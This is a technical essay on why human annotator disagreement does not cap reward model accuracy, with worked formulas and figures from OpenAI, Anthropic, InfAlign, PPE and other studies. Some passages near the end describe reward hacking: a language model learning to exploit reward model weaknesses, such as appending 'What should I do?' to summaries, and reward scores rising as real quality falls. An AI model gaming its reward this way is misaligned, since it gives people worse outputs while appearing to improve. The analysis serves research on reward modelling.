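The common claim that a reward model can't match people's choices more often than people agree with each other is correct only if every pair is either unanimous or a coin flip. In that case, a perfect reward model does no better than a second person, because both match every choice on the unanimous pairs and half the choices on the rest. If all pairs are equally hard and two people agree 63% of the time, a perfect reward model matches about 75% of choices.

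The range of possible ceilings is widest, at 12.5 points, when agreement is 62.5%, close to the rate in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. At Lv and colleagues' agreement rate of 71.4%, the ceiling is between 71.4% and 82.7%. Their model could therefore be 6 to 17 points below it, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many of the model's errors came from ambiguous pairs.

Real datasets probably lie between the extremes. If quality gaps follow a bell curve, as Sun and colleagues assumed, a reward model can be at most about 72% accurate when annotators agree 63% of the time, and about 81% accurate when they agree 73% of the time.

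### Comparing a majority with another person

Collecting three labels per pair does not narrow the range by itself. Three annotators all agree with probability q³ + (1 − q)³ = 1/4 + 3d², so the share of unanimous pairs depends only on the average of d², which the agreement rate already gives. At the 71.4% agreement rate Lv and colleagues reported, 57.1% of pairs should be unanimous, and they found 57.8%.

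Comparing the majority choice of three people with the choice of a fourth does add information. The majority picks the popular response with probability 3q² − 2q³, which equals 1/2 + 3d/2 − 2d³. The fourth person picks it with probability 1/2 + d. Averaged over all pairs, the two agree at a rate of

1/2 + 3 × average of d² − 4 × average of d⁴.

The last term depends on how much the pairs differ in difficulty. If the average of d² stays the same, a mixture of very easy and very hard pairs has a larger average of d⁴, so taking a majority vote helps less. It doesn't help at all if annotators always agree on some pairs and are equally likely to choose either response on the rest.

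The figures from Stiennon and colleagues given earlier allow this comparison: one annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three 77%. If researchers and annotators are interchangeable, the 72% gives an average d² of 0.11, and the 77% then gives an average d⁴ of 0.015. The smallest average of d that fits both is

0.11^1.5 / √0.015 ≈ 0.298,

which puts the ceiling at 79.8% or more. This minimum occurs when 81% of pairs split 87 to 13 and the rest are coin flips. The largest value that fits is 82.5%, when 13% of pairs are unanimous and the rest split 80 to 20. The agreement rate alone would allow anything from 72% to 83%.

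The narrower range is only an illustration, because small changes in the data change it a lot. If the majority had matched the researchers 75% of the time instead of 77%, the range would be 76 to 81%. OpenAI gives no margin of error for either figure.

The researchers and annotators were also not fully interchangeable. On summaries from one small model, annotators agreed with each other 68.6% of the time but with researchers 77.7% of the time. A better test would compare the majority vote of three annotators with the judgment of a fourth from the same group.

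### Misleading estimates of the ceiling

The winning response's share of the votes gives only a rough estimate of q. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes per pair, and the winning design received 74.1% of them on average. *TASTE* describes this figure as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four, and treats it as a natural upper bound on a model's accuracy.

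But each rater's own vote counts towards that majority, as in the MT-Bench reanalysis. If all five raters voted by coin flip, they would split 3–2 on 62.5% of pairs, 4–1 on 31.25%, and 5–0 on 6.25%. The majority would hold 68.75% of the votes on average, although nobody could predict a single vote correctly more than half the time. The paper's second ceiling assumes that a model is always right on 4–1 and 5–0 splits and right half the time on 3–2 splits. For coin flips, that ceiling is also 68.75%.

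Allowing for this effect, an average winning share of 74.1% puts the ceiling for predicting a single label between about 59% and 69%. The models in that study predict the majority of the five votes, which has a different ceiling. If every pair divided people 69 to 31, a perfect model would match the majority about 82% of the time. The paper's warning that any accuracy above 78% is suspect could therefore lead developers to reject a sound result.

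*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups to avoid counting the same votes twice. One group's labels determine the ceiling, and the other group's labels test both the model and the ceiling. The paper treats a model score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the ceiling estimate is too low or that test labels have leaked into training, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance.

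Splitting annotators into two groups does not help if researchers then treat the agreement between the groups as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. *UrbanAlign* (2026) tested a model that judges which of two street scenes looks safer. The majority choices of two random groups of voters matched 81.6% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 81.8%. The paper suggests that the safety category is "fully solved". However, a perfect model could score higher than 81.6%, because it would not have the random error that both groups' majorities contain. If each group had only one voter and there were no ties, the ceiling could be as high as 90%.

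*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates upper bounds on model performance from how closely individual people's ratings track the combined ratings. It warns that models may exceed these bounds because the bounds are only estimates. A model could exceed even a perfectly measured bound of this kind, since a typical person is not the best possible predictor of the combined ratings.

### Reported accuracies

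OpenAI's 2020 summarization project allows the most direct comparison, because the team measured people and reward models on the same kinds of pairs. The table gives results for the larger reward model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The ± figures are one standard error, and the last column is calculated from the formula above.

| Summaries compared | Two annotators agree | Annotator matches majority of others | Reward model matches annotator | Possible ceiling |
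|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline model | 68.6% ± 1.7% | 74.4% ± 2.0% | 70.8% ± 1.8% | 69–80% |
| Larger baseline model | 70.8% ± 2.6% | 73.1% ± 2.9% | 69.7% ± 1.1% | 71–82% |
| Larger model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9% | 66.0% ± 7.6% | 62.3% ± 2.1% | 60–73% |
| News articles | 66.9% | – | 66.5% | 67–79% |

The reward model matched annotators about as often as annotators matched each other. It was trained only on Reddit posts, so its result on news articles is notable. Each of the differences between the second and fourth columns could be due to chance.

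The third column is better evidence against the common claim. One way to predict an annotator's choice is to follow the majority of several other people, so the ceiling must be at least as high as that method's accuracy. For the small baseline model, the majority was 5.8 points more accurate than a single person and 3.6 points more accurate than the reward model. The reward model therefore probably had room to improve even where it appeared to have reached human level.

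OpenAI's test with edited summaries shows that a human-level score can be misleading. The reward model preferred the improved version 83.7% of the time, close to the annotators' 85.6%. Yet the two made the same choice on only 76.7% of pairs, excluding those where the annotator was uncertain. They would have agreed on about 74% even if their choices had been unrelated from pair to pair. The reward model had learned to score improvements higher but could barely predict which ones people would reject. Always choosing the improved version would match about 86% of the annotators' choices, so the highest achievable accuracy was at least 9 points above the reward model's.

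Later reward models have scored above the agreement rate. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 77.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 77.0% on its harmlessness data and 76.4% on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. The last figure is above the 72% agreement between annotators in OpenAI's training data and well within the possible range of 72 to 83%.

The reward model's 77.7% accuracy is above even the highest ceiling that the formula allows for Anthropic's 63% agreement rate. This doesn't contradict the formula, which applies only when both figures describe the same people and the same kind of pairs. Anthropic's 63% compares researchers with crowdworkers on a small and possibly difficult sample, while the reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices on a general test set. By the same formula, an accuracy of 77.7% implies that two crowdworkers would agree on those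 pairs at least 65% of the time. The reward model may also have had an advantage that a second crowdworker would lack, because the person who chose between the replies had written the user's side of the conversation, which may reveal what that person likes.

For many test sets, nobody can calculate the ceiling. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PPE benchmark, which contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to LMArena, with one vote per pair of responses. The most accurate predictor, a combination of AI judges, matched 68.6% of the votes, and the best reward model matched 66.6%. These results show only that the ceiling is at least 68.6% and that two visitors would agree at least 57% of the time. They don't show whether the mismatches on the remaining third of votes come from the predictors or the voters.

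### Self-agreement in the memory study

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its reward model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own choices. The model weights about a dozen features of the two responses, such as length, headings and whether personal assumptions are justified. It matched participants' choices on 72.8% of the 291 pairs they had rated "much better". An AI judge matched 58.1%, and always choosing the response written without memories would have matched 55.0%. Participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices three days later, and the paper describes the model's accuracy as approaching that rate.

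That these figures are close doesn't show that the model is near the ceiling. The 73.9% comes from only 46 choices, so its standard error is about 6.5 points. Self-agreement, like agreement between two people, is also a lower limit on the ceiling, because a person's second choice contains fresh random error that a perfect predictor of the first choice would not have.

The formula's upper limit does not apply here because participants' own ratings determined which pairs were in the test. In the earlier example where every pair has a gap of 1, people repeat 66% of their "much better" choices, but a perfect reward model matches 85% of them. The formula would give a limit of 78% or less.

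The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what information the model has about the person. The researchers always tested the model on participants who weren't in its training data, so it had to rely mostly on tastes that people share, plus whatever the retrieved memories showed. Someone who always wants short answers can be perfectly consistent and still be hard for such a model to predict.

The model matched 88.8% of choices on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident and about 63% on the quarter where it was least confident. The accuracy ceiling for the most confident quarter must therefore be well above the overall self-agreement rate. The low accuracy on the least confident quarter could come from inconsistent choices or from preferences that the features don't capture.

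### What changes the ceiling

Using *majority labels* as the target usually raises the maximum accuracy, because combining several people's choices removes some of their random error. If every pair splits people 75 to 25, a perfect reward model matches 75% of single labels, 84% of majorities of three, and 95% of majorities of nine. On evenly split pairs, it matches 50% of labels however many people vote.

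This effect can make AI judges look better than they are, as in the comparisons described earlier. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge graded 168 images. The judge gave the same grade as the majority 67.9% of the time, while two people gave the same grade 57.6% of the time. When the researchers compared the judge with one person at a time, its chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 to 0.58, against an average of 0.53 between people. Most of the judge's apparent lead came from comparing it with the majority instead of with individual people.

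Knowing who the annotator is can also raise the ceiling. In the earlier example with two groups of opposite tastes, it rises from 50% to 95%. *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022) reports an experiment in which models became more accurate when given an identifier for each annotator. If one person or team supplies every label, a model can learn their habits without an identifier. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) uses this to explain why models that detect abnormal brain recordings can exceed the usual agreement between specialists on a dataset that a single team labelled. Such a model may predict the team's labels well without being better at diagnosis.

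Human disagreement doesn't limit a reward model's accuracy on tests with verifiable answers. One response is correct and the other is not, so a perfect model would score 100%, apart from any mistakes in the test. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks based mainly on correctness instead of votes. These scores were about 10 points above the best previous results.

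A reward model trained on inconsistent human labels could in principle score 100% on tests where one answer is known to be correct, because random labeling errors shrink the gap between its scores for two answers without reversing their order. In practice, reward models make many errors of their own. Frick and colleagues tested them on human votes and on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from a single language model. The reward model that did best on the human votes, with 66.6% accuracy, chose the correct answer 79% of the time in mathematics, 59% on difficult science questions, and 69% on average over five subjects. Its accuracy was similar on both tests, but human disagreement can partly explain only its errors on the human votes.

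### The argument for a "preference ceiling"

Ball (2025) argues in *CAPE* that training on human preferences has a structural limit. Annotators disagree on 30 to 50% of subtle comparisons, so methods that learn from their choices stop improving at that level, and "more compute amplifies this noise rather than reducing it". Ball proposes writing requirements as rules that software can check, such as recommending only drugs on a hospital's approved list, and training models to satisfy them.

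The figure is plausible, since Anthropic's 63% agreement rate means people disagreed on 37% of pairs. But disagreement of 30 to 50% corresponds to an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 50% to 82%. The ceiling also applies only to how often a reward model can match single labels. If 60% of people prefer one response, two annotators will disagree 48% of the time, but with enough labels a reward model can still identify the more popular response with near certainty.

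More training data reduces the effect of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with simulated choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model. Random error reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, so even a perfect reward model would have matched only 66.4% of them. The scaling trend that the researchers had found with error-free labels persisted, though it fitted slightly less well. They suspect that more samples are needed for the errors to average out. The simulated errors were independent, so the experiment doesn't cover biases that annotators share.

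Ball also cites research in which a language model's reward scores kept rising during training while its quality fell. Ball says people judged the quality, but the researchers used a second reward model instead. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar decline with real annotators. Light training against their reward model improved summaries, but with much heavier training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Disagreement is only one cause of this serious problem. A reward model trained on too few examples will overrate some responses even if its annotators never disagree.

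The argument holds up better when limited to two problems that more data won't fix. One is a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for confident but false answers. The other is that no single response can satisfy people who want opposite things. Written rules can help with the first problem if their writers know what to check, but they settle the second only when the writers choose whose preference counts.

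Ball's own evidence comes from five annotators who judged 500 outputs. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.42 when they answered a broad question, such as whether an output was good medical advice. It rose to 0.73 when the question named specific requirements, and to 0.98 when annotators ran a rule-checking program and reported its result. The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 supports asking more precise questions, but the 0.98 mostly shows that people can report what a program displays. High agreement doesn't show that the rules cover everything users care about, and Ball accepts that beauty, humour and creative insight still require preference data.

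(The reported percentages are also puzzling. The broad question had 63.2% raw agreement, which with only two possible answers would give a corrected figure of 0.26 at most. Annotators must have had more options, or the percentage must measure something else.)

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A reward model can be a good guide for training even when its accuracy on individual labels is low. Suppose it always identifies the more popular response, but only 60% of people prefer that response in each pair. Its accuracy is then 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a quality gap of 0.41, and ten improvements of this size add up to a gap of 4.1. If the model's assumption that gaps add is correct, 98% of people would prefer the final response to the original.

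In OpenAI's summary project, the reward model matched only about 70% of annotators' choices between baseline summaries. Annotators still preferred summaries from the language model trained with it to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

A reward model with high accuracy can still lead to poor results, because the test may contain few examples of the mistakes that a language model will learn to exploit in training. For example, when posts told embarrassing stories without asking for advice, OpenAI's smaller reward model usually scored a human-written summary higher if the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end. Few ordinary test pairs would reveal this weakness, but a language model could learn to add the question to every summary.

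Frick and colleagues directly measured how useful reward models are for training. They had nine reward models each pick good and bad responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Visitors to LMArena compared the resulting models in 12,190 votes. Judging by the models' ratings, the best one would beat the original Llama model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

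A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results better than the other measures, including how well it ranked whole language models. Scores on RewardBench were negatively correlated with the results. The new benchmark's overall correlation with them was 0.77, but the experiment covered only nine reward models, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also used only one base model and one training method.

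A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt tended to predict the outcome better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Two reward models with the same overall accuracy may therefore not be equally useful if one makes scattered errors on close pairs and the other consistently rewards the same fault.
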